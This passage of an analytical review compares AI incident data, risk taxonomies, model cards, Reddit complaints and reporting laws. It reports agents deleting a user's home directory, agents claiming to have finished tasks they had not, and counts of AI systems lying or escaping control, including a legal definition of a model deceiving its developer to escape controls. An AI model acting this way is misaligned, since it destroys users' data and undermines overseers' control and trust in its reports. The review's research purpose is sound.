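| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |

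Malicious use appeared in 40% of the incidents, mostly as deepfakes made for fraud, political deception or pornography. In another 80 cases, somebody used AI where others expected human work, for example to illustrate a book cover. The failures a deployer could most easily test for were less common. Hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, contributed to 11% of incidents, and users' failure to check AI output in professional work contributed to 5%. The two often occurred together, as when lawyers submitted court filings that cited cases a model had invented, and checking the output would have prevented the harm.

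The finished taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 types of failure in four categories. Li and colleagues began with the harms in Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy and in a 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, and moved privacy into a category of its own. They found only one harm that was missing from the literature they had reviewed, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". It occurs when AI-generated material floods a channel meant for human work, such as a job-application portal. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online. An organisation can suffer this harm without using AI, which may be why researchers who start from AI systems had overlooked it.

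Finding only one new harm in 499 incidents suggests that researchers' lists rarely lack a category for events that make the news. It is weaker evidence about events that don't. The count is also low partly because the coders started with a long list and could stretch its categories to fit the incidents.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had never used the system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most harm fell on the system's users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible given the number of deepfakes in their data. But the earlier team used language models to code the incidents, so the difference in methods may explain part of the gap.

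Two of the study's coding decisions limit what a deployer can learn from it. Where a report did not say whether anyone had been hurt, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, they assumed that a chatbot was wrong when it persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. They also put developers and deployers in a single group, so the results do not show how often a company suffered because of a system it had bought rather than built.

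### What companies keep to themselves

Most of a deployer's AI problems probably never reach a journalist. Companies have legal and financial reasons to stay silent, as Abercrombie and colleagues noted, and so do individuals. Li and colleagues suspect that unauthorized use of AI by employees is common but rarely reported because employees hide it.

US securities filings offer a rare test of how much companies reveal when the law requires disclosure. Listed companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk either before or afterwards.

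When a company had only deployed the AI system, its filings had already mentioned the relevant type of risk in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% when it had supplied the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. A large company may also reasonably decide that one failure is too small to matter to its investors. Under either explanation, the company's filings are a poor guide to what its AI systems did, though this does not imply that it broke the law.

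Even companies that publish their failures may do so late. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour by its AI agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four more reports followed in October. OpenAI rated two of those incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. As of October, it had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

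Researchers who stopped collecting incidents in July would probably have missed most of these cases. OpenAI has staff who study its agents' behaviour, whereas a retailer that rents an agent may have only the supplier's logs and little to gain from publishing them.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could fill some of these gaps, but they are narrow and partly delayed. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. An incident is serious if it leads to:

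- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The supplier normally has 15 days to notify a national authority, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues read the Act as placing reporting duties on deployers as well.

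The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents under Article 73 has also been postponed. The article is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and a company could argue that it has none until the rules for such systems take effect. Banks, which are among the deployers with most at stake, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), though they still have to tell customers about their chatbots.

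A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Companies that use the models do not have this duty.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three kinds of incident qualify only if harm has occurred: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control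 over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes effect in January 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

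These laws would add few of the cases that deployers most need to learn from. The tracker's software classes only 26% of reported incidents as high-risk under the EU Act, although language models assigned this label least reliably in the June check. Neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish the reports they receive. If a chatbot misstated a bereavement fare and cost a customer a few hundred dollars, the error would not count as a serious incident under EU law or a critical one under California law.

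## Model cards, researchers' lists and news incidents compared

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to explain what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A group including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru proposed the format in 2019. It is now common on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. A developer can use the card to record a weakness on the day of release, before it causes an incident that appears in the news.

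Rao and colleagues compared model cards with researchers' lists and news incidents to find out whether AI developers worry about the harms that reach the news. They concluded that developers and researchers both pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. Their figures support a narrower version of that claim, and also show a larger gap that matters more to deployers.

### What developers write on the cards

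In July 2024 Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, where about 60% of models had one. They found that 64,116 of the cards, or 14%, had sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar topics. On 52,983 of those cards the developer had left the template's request for risk information in place, and some others only referred readers to a different card. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described at least one risk.

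In *RiskRAG*, a paper about a tool that suggests risks to developers, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) say that 14% of model cards mention risks. The figure is closer to 2% if a card must name a risk to count.

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% exactly duplicated another card's, and only 2,672 had unique text. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers adapt somebody else's model and keep its card. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the sections into short statements, such as "generates factually incorrect information", and then removed repeats with software and then by hand. The remaining 2,863 distinct risks make up the AI Model Risk Catalog.

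Some of these risks are specific enough to help a deployer. Developers warn, for example, that a model struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly, word fragments), with a particular dialect, or with images that show JPEG compression. A company could test for any of these before adopting the model. Other warnings, such as "makes mistakes", apply to every model. Many cards also give deployers direct advice, such as not to rely solely on a model for urgent medical decisions.

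Developers who write about risk may not be typical. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found a strong association between documenting risks and evaluating the model. But high performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable. A high score is therefore not a reliable sign that the developer has looked for faults and reported them.

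### Three sources in seven domains

Rao and colleagues compared the sources using the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They took 967 entries from the repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database as it stood in January 2025. The repository's entries kept the labels its own team had given them. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each of the developers' risks and each incident three times, and kept any domain it assigned at least twice.

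| Domain | Developers (37,401 mentions) | Researchers (967 entries) | News (869 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
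| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers concentrate on what they can observe in the model itself. Discrimination and system failures make up 82% of the risk mentions in their model cards, but 51% of news incidents. Developers rarely mention malicious use, which depends on the people who use the model. Researchers' lists give malicious use a share much closer to its share of incidents, but give misinformation less than half its share. Researchers also devote 18% of their entries to socioeconomic and environmental harm, which accounts for under 4% of incidents and almost none of the developers' mentions.

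Rao and colleagues say that developers and researchers both underrepresent misinformation, but the evidence about developers is weak. Misinformation accounts for 10.2% of the risks developers list and 12.9% of the 869 news incidents. That difference amounts to 23 incidents, and GPT-4o probably mislabelled more than that.

Rao and colleagues say that socioeconomic harm, human-computer interaction and privacy together appear nearly three times as often in research as in incidents, and over ten times as often as in developers' cards. Based on the paper's own counts, the first ratio is 2.8, but the second is 9.1, not over ten. The second ratio also varies widely by category, from 4 for privacy to 35 for socioeconomic harm.

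The other error is more misleading. The introduction says that "the largest share of incidents" involves malicious use and misinformation. Those two domains account for 35% of incidents, compared with 51% for discrimination and system failures. Discrimination alone accounts for more incidents than malicious use. A reader could easily conclude that experts had missed most of what goes wrong, but the domains that developers write about most cover about half of the incidents.

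The developers' column is the least reliable of the three because it counts all 37,401 mentions, including copies, so each distinct risk is counted 13 times on average. If a thousand people adapt a model whose card has one sentence about bias, they add a thousand mentions of bias, though most of them may never have read the card. Rao and colleagues defend counting copies by pointing out that a risk can also appear in several research papers and a harm in several news reports. The comparison is fair for research papers, since the repository counts a risk again whenever another framework lists it, but not for news, because the database groups 4,406 reports into 869 incidents and the study counts each incident once.

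Changes over time also suggest that the column partly reflects copying between cards. Misinformation's share of developers' risks fell by about two-thirds between October 2022 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in that period, so developers are unlikely to have lost interest in false outputs, and the drop probably came from copying different cards.

The shares also depend on the choice of categories. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same mentions from the model cards with a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, the share classed as socioeconomic and environmental harm rose from 0.5% to 4.1%.

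### Whether researchers overlook fraud

The MIT list covers the impersonation of a trusted person for money in its subdomain "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Slattery and colleagues describe scammers who train a model on somebody's speech or writing and then ask that person's contacts for help. The incident records contain similar cases, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

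Researchers and developers both include fraud, but they give it less weight than its share of incidents. Fraud makes up 14.7% of the incidents, 4.6% of the researchers' entries and 2.4% of the developers' mentions. The gap for researchers is 10 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 13 points, so chance is not a good explanation.

Malicious use makes up a smaller share of the researchers' entries than of the news incidents, and fraud also explains the whole gap. The rest of the domain makes up 12% of their entries but only 8% of incidents. Compared with the news record, researchers write more about cyberattacks and weapons and less about scams.

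Even so, researchers don't write lists as forecasts, so a 10-point gap does not show that they misjudge how common fraud is. If the 967 entries were split evenly among the 23 subdomains in that version, each would have 4.3%. Fraud has slightly more and ranks ninth. A company that relies on a single framework, rather than the merged list, may not come across fraud. In the March 2026 version of the repository, 73% of frameworks mention some kind of malicious use, but only 37% mention fraud.

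Shares are also a poor measure of attention because they add up to 100%. If a developer adds five sentences about bias to a card, the share for fraud falls even though the text about fraud hasn't changed. The incident shares don't account for severity, so a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll counts as much as the theft from the Canadian immigrants.

The fraud subdomain's description includes students' plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images, so some of the 14.7% is probably not fraud in the ordinary sense. A bank that wants to stop criminals from impersonating its customers can learn little from the total.

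Labelling errors may have widened the gap. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it agreed with the human labels on 83% of the repository's entries and with a manual check on 84% of 50 risks from model cards. With so few model-card risks, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from 71% to 92%. A later review of the finished catalogue found under 1% of its risks in the wrong category. These checks covered risks from researchers and developers but did not cover incidents.

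The errors in the repository test were also concentrated in the domains at issue. GPT-4o put 32 entries into malicious use, and 26 into misinformation, that the repository's team had put elsewhere. Rao and colleagues reasonably argue that many of these entries fit either domain. But people labelled the researchers' column and GPT-4o labelled the incidents, so if GPT-4o applies the malicious use label more readily than people do, researchers will seem to neglect that domain. The 32 entries are about 3% of the repository, while the gap for malicious use as a whole is 6 points. GPT-4o presumably moved some entries the other way, so the net effect could be smaller. The effect is probably too small to explain the 10-point gap for fraud.

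The evidence suggests that researchers' lists give fraud less weight than news coverage does. It is much weaker evidence that they underweight fraud relative to how often it actually happens, because journalists' preference for deepfake scams over duller failures may explain an unknown share of the gap.

### A larger gap, in ordinary failures

The largest gap is within the domain of system failures, which makes up 23% of researchers' entries and 24% of incidents. In that domain, 202 of the 208 incidents fall under "Lack of capability or robustness", meaning that a system did its job badly, compared with only 70 of the researchers' 225 entries. Most of the researchers' other entries in the domain concern AI systems that pursue their own goals, have dangerous capabilities or make decisions that nobody can explain.

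Lack of capability or robustness has a 16-point gap between its share of incidents and its share of entries, compared with 10 points for fraud. None of the paper's three main takeaways mentions it. The third-largest gap, 8.5 points, is for "False or misleading information", the category that the AI Incident Database's software assigned to the Air Canada case. These two gaps probably matter more than the fraud gap to a company deciding how to test its own chatbot. Developers cover both risks better, devoting 35% of their mentions to lack of capability and 10% to false information.

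A second collection of news stories helps to show which gaps depend on the choice of database. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used language models to find reports of AI incidents in English and Chinese news. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents and classified these using the MIT categories. About two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial archive of Chinese news. The table compares the six most common subdomains in RiskNet with the figures from Rao and colleagues.

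| Subdomain | Researchers | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 7.2% | 23.2% | 19.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5.0% | 0.9% | 18.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 4.6% | 14.7% | 11.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 5.6% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Compromise of privacy | 5.6% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

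Ordinary failures, fraud and false information each make up about three times as large a share of news incidents as of researchers' entries, whichever collection we use. The gaps are therefore less likely to be a quirk of the AI Incident Database, which depends on a small group of contributors.

Researchers give cyberattacks and weapons more than five times the subdomain's share of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but barely a quarter of its share in RiskNet. Relying on only one of these comparisons might therefore lead to opposite advice about whether researchers should write more or less about cyberattacks. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in incidents, since RiskNet runs to the end of 2025, but most of it probably comes from how each team chose and labelled its news sources.

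RiskNet's labels are also rough. Zhang and colleagues let an incident have several subdomains, and the model they used scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong subdomain labels. The agreement on three subdomains is therefore more informative than any single percentage, but it doesn't correct for what journalists leave out, because both collections consist mostly of news.

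As with fraud, a low share of entries doesn't mean researchers have missed ordinary failures. They may have little to add after writing that an AI system can be unreliable, whereas there are many ways to describe a system that pursues its own goals. But people who use the merged list will find less detail about ordinary failures than they would expect from the news.

### Harms that are slow to reach the news

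Researchers' largest surplus is in socioeconomic and environmental harm. Rao and colleagues defend this attention as "forward-looking", because the news tends to miss slow harms. They make a similar case for attention to overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency, which they say could be early signs of wider problems in the workplace.

The argument is plausible, but it fits poorly with Rao and colleagues' conclusion about fraud. They credit researchers with foresight for giving a harm a larger share than the news does, at least for these societal harms, but diagnose a blind spot when researchers give a harm a smaller share. Under that approach, it is hard to see what result would have shown researchers paying too much attention to a societal harm.

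If the news misses slow harms, every other harm's share of incidents is too high. Suppose socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of all incidents, as it does of researchers' entries. Malicious use would fall from 22% to 19% of incidents, closing more than half of the gap with researchers. Fraud would fall from 14.7% to 12.5%, still far above 4.6%. The finding about fraud would therefore still hold, but the broader claim that researchers neglect malicious use would lose most of its support.

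### Developers are not deployers

None of the three columns records what happens to deployers. The developers in this study upload models to Hugging Face, often after adapting someone else's. They include hobbyists as well as large companies, and some are also researchers. The study leaves out companies' internal records. Many businesses build their chatbots on commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, and the main ones are not on Hugging Face.

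A model card can list false statements as a risk, but it can't cover specific cases such as an airline's chatbot contradicting the airline's refund page. To find such hazards, a deployer has to combine the card with knowledge of its own policies, customers and legal duties.

Rao and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They recommend that any description of a risk should at least specify the situation and context in which harm might occur. One model card in their catalogue describes a text-to-video model's risk only as "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a scam, a political hoax or merely a convincing advertisement. Rao and colleagues also suggest that developers use risk taxonomies as "cheatsheets" when they write cards. A taxonomy might remind developers to mention fraud, but they still would not know which company's staff will receive the fake video call.

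The paper also lists the groups whose views its three sources lack, including end users, affected communities and specialists in healthcare, finance and energy. End users are probably the easiest of these to study, because many describe their experiences online.

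## Harms that AI users describe on Reddit

People often complain about AI products on Reddit, a site of thousands of forums called subreddits. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a taxonomy of AI harms from these posts. They hoped to find harms that experts' lists miss, and to find them sooner. The posts contain some of these harms, but fewer than the paper suggests, and the paper doesn't emphasise the ones that matter most to deployers.

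### From posts to categories

The team prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap language model, to flag posts that described a harm or concern involving AI. They first ran it on a sample of posts from active subreddits in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of flagged posts. They then ran it on 5.7 million posts from those subreddits, going back to January 2025. The model flagged 575,000, about 10%.

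The same model then built the taxonomy in three steps:

1. It summarised each flagged post and extracted about five short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks".
2. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, removing duplicates, until 43,000 remained.
3. It arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into categories, each with between two and eight subcategories.

This produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The model then gave each post every label that applied. Computing cost about $3,500 in total.

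The third step discards more than half of the merged concepts, starting with the rarest. New hazards are usually rare at first, so the method may discard some of the hazards it is meant to find. The structure is also suspiciously regular, with four subcategories in 11 of the 12 categories and three in the other. Users' troubles are unlikely to divide so evenly, so the number of subcategories probably comes more from the model than from the posts.

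### Comparing the lists in both directions

Two researchers checked whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the 24 MIT subdomains. They judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: power concentration, environmental harm and AI welfare. Some of the partial matches are generous. For example, the researchers matched "Competitive dynamics", the subdomain about AI races, with a subcategory about vendors who exaggerate what their products can do.

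The posts mentioned the three missing topics, but too rarely for the model to create subcategories for them. The filter may also have removed some posts on these topics, because the team set it to reject hypothetical harms unless the writer was clearly distressed. A calm post about what AI might do to the balance of power would not have counted.

The paper doesn't count how many Reddit subcategories have a counterpart in the MIT list, but its appendix pairs the MIT subdomains with Reddit categories. Of the 47 Reddit subcategories, 40 appear there, by name or through their parent category. The seven without a counterpart are grief over AI companions, anxiety about AI, predatory lending and four kinds of user frustration.

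In the main text of the paper, Rowe and colleagues name four harms that they say the MIT list lacks: grief over AI companions, premature AI adoption at work, unfair algorithms for gig workers, and the use of people's data for training without consent. But in the appendix, they match the last two with MIT subdomains and partly match the second. The table below covers the main examples and one harm that they do not present as new. The post counts cover whole categories or subcategories, some of which include other complaints.

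| Harm | Posts | Closest MIT subdomain | Absent or coarse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an AI companion | 8,477 | Overreliance and unsafe use | Absent |
| Premature AI adoption at work | 12,017 | Overreliance and unsafe use | Coarse |
| Algorithms that manage gig workers | 34,023 | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Coarse |
| Four kinds of privacy harm | 73,815 | Compromise of privacy | Coarse |
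| No human to appeal to | 22,796 | Governance failure | Absent |

Posts about lost companions surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, a model to which some users had grown attached. They surged again in February 2026, when the company retired GPT-4o for good. The hazard in these posts is a company's decision to take an AI system away. The MIT subdomain on overreliance, where a coder might put them because it mentions emotional dependence, concerns people becoming attached to a system. The remedies also differ, since giving notice, letting users export their chats and phasing the model out slowly can reduce the grief but would not prevent the attachment.

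Few businesses sell AI companions, but any business that rents a model depends on a supplier that can change or retire it. Another 13,986 posts describe software updates that broke something users relied on. Rowe and colleagues match these with "Lack of capability or robustness", although the new version may be capable but different from the old one.

In the posts about premature adoption, employees describe executives who order them to use AI without knowing what it can do, and who leave them to correct its output. The taxonomy has no subcategory for this, and many of the posts are filed under vendors' exaggerated claims, a subcategory that took up a growing share of the dataset over the 18 months. Slattery and colleagues do have a category for it, because their description of "Overreliance and unsafe use" includes inappropriate "expectations of AI systems". But a manager who reads that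 name will probably think of staff who fail to check a chatbot's answers, not the decision to buy the chatbot. This is a serious weakness for deployers, who create this hazard themselves and pay for the wasted hours.

Gig workers, such as delivery drivers and people paid to label data, complain about unpredictable pay and arbitrary penalties. One driver accepted an order at 2.45pm, was told to collect it by 2.43pm, and then lost points for lateness. These complaints fit the MIT subdomain on employment quality, which mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". But the subdomain also covers jobs lost to automation, which need a very different remedy from scheduling errors.

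The claim about privacy is weaker. Rowe and colleagues say that the MIT list treats privacy as a single category, while Reddit users describe four kinds of harm: leaks of personal data, leaks of commercial data, surveillance, and training on people's data without consent. But nearly every category in their taxonomy has four subcategories, and their appendix matches these four privacy harms to three different MIT subdomains.

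The distinctions are still useful to a company. One poster saw a junior developer paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot while fixing a database query. The company's software checked email attachments for customer data, but nothing checked what staff entered into a browser. The label "Compromise of privacy" covers the episode but doesn't show which controls to check. Better browser controls wouldn't protect customers if their data leaked from the chatbot's supplier.

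The paper gives less attention to the 22,796 posts from people who could not get past an automated system to someone with the authority to fix their problem. But these posts show why the MIT list's lack of a subdomain for complaints and remedies matters to anyone running a customer service bot. Even reaching an employee may not be enough, as Jake Moffatt found with Air Canada.

### Agents that act without permission

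Posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, when tools that can operate a user's computer became widely available. In one post, a user said that an agent had deleted their home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. Rowe and colleagues assigned 8,933 posts to the subcategory for runaway agents, and found that users worried both about what an agent could do and about being unable to tell what it had done. Some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

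The team's choice of subreddits probably exaggerates the rise. They selected forums that had many AI complaints in May and June 2026, at the end of the period. This would include forums where complaints grew rapidly in 2026 but miss those where complaints were common in early 2025 and then declined. The paper also measures agents' share of all posts, but that doesn't remove this bias.

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government, counted over 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly double the June figure. The observatory collects its cases from posts on X, and Eastern Eye (2026) reported that most of those in 2026 came from software developers. Its count therefore also depends on who notices a problem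 and chooses to post about it. The cases that OpenAI disclosed about its own agents don't have this weakness, and most date from May or June 2026. A real rise seems likely, but none of these sources shows whether agents fail more often per task or people use them more.

### Complaints, fears and harms

Reddit's users are not representative of US adults. Gottfried and Park (2025) surveyed 5,022 US adults for *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* and found that 26% used the site. The share was about 40% among college graduates and 15% among people with no more than a high school education. People who post about AI in the 1,000 most aggrieved forums are presumably even less representative.

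The model classified over 70% of the posts as describing harm to the person who wrote them, whereas most of the generative AI incidents in the news harmed people who had never used the system. Fraud, scams and impersonation account for 2.8% of the Reddit posts, compared with 14.7% of the news incidents that Rao and colleagues counted. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the categories differ and scam victims may not know that AI was involved. But they suggest that the prominence of fraud depends heavily on the source, while ordinary errors are common in both. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies appear in 16% of the posts, and technical failures in 14%.

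Many of the 575,000 posts don't describe AI harms. Two researchers checked 50 of the posts the filter had flagged and agreed with it on 35, a precision of 70%. At that rate, about 170,000 posts were wrongly included, though with such a small sample the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The team accepted these errors to miss as few real harms as possible, and expected later labelling to remove some of the wrongly included posts.

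The filter probably misses more harm posts than the paper suggests. Rowe and colleagues report a recall of 0.97, meaning that the filter caught 97% of the harm posts in their test. They tested it on equal numbers of flagged and rejected posts, and found one harm among the 50 rejected. But in the full collection, the filter rejected nine times as many posts as it flagged. If one in 50 of those 5.2 million rejected posts also described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts, and its recall was closer to 80%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single post.

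The most common category by far is user frustration, which the model assigned to 45% of the posts. A post can have several labels, and people who describe a serious harm are usually frustrated too. But the largest subcategory, with 99,458 posts, is for minor annoyances such as bad formatting and long-winded answers. Rowe and colleagues reasonably advise policymakers to give routine complaints a low priority. Companies should be slower to dismiss them, because another 77,377 posts concern interrupted work, and a delay that irritates one employee can be expensive across a large workforce.

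Fears are harder to interpret than complaints. One user had treated a chatbot as a therapist, telling it about intrusive thoughts, and later deleted the account. The user was terrified that the conversations would leak or that the police would see them, although the post mentions no leak. The distress was real, and the paper counts distress as a harm. But a company that read the 36,045 posts about exposed personal data as a count of leaks would badly overestimate how many had occurred. The largest subcategory of psychological harm, with 40,959 posts, is anxiety about AI itself.

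The dataset can't separate feared harms from actual ones, because the model recorded six features of each post but not whether the harm had happened. Annotators for the AIAAIC database do record this, and the Reddit team could easily add it. Even then, the dataset wouldn't show whether a poster was right about the cause. One job applicant who was rejected within five minutes of a recorded interview concluded, perhaps correctly but with no way of knowing, that an AI must have analysed their expressions and tone of voice.

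For these reasons, the post counts are poor estimates of how often harms occur, though a single credible post can reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. Deployers may get more from the method than from the Reddit data. Rowe and colleagues suggest running the same process on support tickets and customer feedback, from which a company could learn about its own customers and products. The company could also check those complaints against its records, which nobody can do with an anonymous post.

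### What people name when asked

A survey can reach people who would never post a complaint. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States. It builds on the taxonomy of failures that the same group had drawn from 499 news incidents. The group wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 types of failure, almost all about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Eight people with training in responsible AI, mostly graduate students, checked that each scenario illustrated the intended failure.

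Each participant received one scenario. About half read only how someone was using the chatbot, for example to find a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to name something that could go wrong and a possible consequence. The rest also read what went wrong, in this example that the recipe contained nuts, and had to name only a possible consequence.

Before the scenarios, participants gave their opinion of generative AI's impact. Those who mentioned risks mostly named harms to society, including job losses (12.8% of answers), environmental damage (11.6%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The Reddit taxonomy has no category for environmental harm. People evidently care about it, but using a chatbot rarely gives them a specific incident of environmental harm to post about.

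The scenarios drew out more practical risks. To classify the answers, Li and colleagues had to add punishment at school, punishment at work and lost productivity to their earlier list of harms. They also had to widen another entry to cover legal consequences in general. The punishments are for using AI where a teacher or employer doesn't allow it. Employees hide such use, so it rarely reaches the news. For the employer, the hazard is the secret use itself, because nobody checks what the tool produces or what data goes into it.

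These additions depend partly on what the researchers chose to ask. About a third of the scenarios involved schools, colleges or assignments, so it isn't surprising that participants often thought of academic punishment.

The scenarios also show how much a risk depends on what people are using the system for. The nut recipe and a chatbot's claim that no African country's name begins with K were both meant to illustrate a failure of common sense. Participants associated the recipe with bodily injury, but for the trivia question they mostly mentioned wasted time, false beliefs and a loss of trust. A company can't tell how serious a type of failure is until it knows which of its products could fail in that way.

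Participants most often named problems they could see in a chatbot's output. When asked what could go wrong, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory answers and 27% described hallucinations. Very few mentioned malicious use, which featured in 40% of the news incidents, or developers' improper collection of data. They also rarely mentioned developers' failure to be clear about what a model can't do, a problem a deployer would want to raise before signing a contract.

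Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap in people's awareness, but the evidence for that is limited, because people may know about a hazard and still not mention it unprompted. They asked participants for only one thing that could go wrong, so the survey recorded the first problem that came to mind. As the researchers acknowledge, most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as wrongdoers. When participants read about a misuse, they often found it believable. Everyone who read that students were using the chatbot to write their essays thought it very likely to happen.

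The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. Of the participants, 93% already used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, while another 2025 survey found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. More than half of the participants' explanations for their views of AI's capabilities were entirely positive. People who avoid AI, or who lose out when somebody else uses it, had little influence on the results.

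None of the scenarios put participants in the position of running a chatbot for customers either, so they were unlikely to bring up a hazard like Air Canada's liability. Employees who judge what an AI agent might do in their own jobs are closer to that position, because they know how a mistake would hurt their employer.

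## Risks of AI agents at work, checked against ten frameworks

In August 2026, La Malfa and colleagues concluded that existing lists of AI risks were not designed for the organisational and operational risks that agents bring to a workplace. Their comparison with ten older frameworks supports that conclusion, but workers who tried to use two older lists found a category for nearly every risk. A language model had come up with the risks before the researchers asked employees about AI agents in their own lines of work.

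### From job tasks to risk scenarios

The team started with O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in hundreds of occupations. They used 2,078 of these tasks, all done on computers, from 209 jobs in 20 industries. One task for acute care nurses, for example, is to diagnose conditions that could make a patient deteriorate quickly.

They gave each task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked for up to five things that could go wrong if an AI agent did the task or helped with it. They told the model to consider three levels: the agent's technical capability, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on organisations and society. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. It labelled each one with a severity, from minimal to critical, and as either "automation", where the agent does the task without the worker, or "augmentation", where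 the agent helps the worker do it.

This method can predict hazards that nobody has reported yet. But it bases each scenario on a short task description, without details such as the employer's staffing or safety culture. La Malfa and colleagues suggest adding such details in future work.

To check the scenarios, the team recruited 45 workers from 10 of the jobs. Each worker rated ten scenarios about their own job on ten measures, from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.03 for plausibility, 3.94 for connection to the task and 3.70 for usefulness. Workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the check covered only 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the total, although La Malfa and colleagues say that the workers evaluated 450.

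The workers rated scenarios that the model had produced and did not list hazards of their own, so the plausibility ratings can identify implausible scenarios but not missing ones. For example, they would not reveal a danger that a nurse knew about but the model had not generated.

A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated the plausibility of all 8,356 scenarios, giving an average score of 4.81. The team chose a model from a different company because models tend to favour their own outputs. To test Gemini's consistency, though, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a score was positive, neutral or negative. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because an average of 4.81 means that Gemini gave nearly every scenario a positive score, and two models that both do this will nearly always agree.

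### Drawing up the categories

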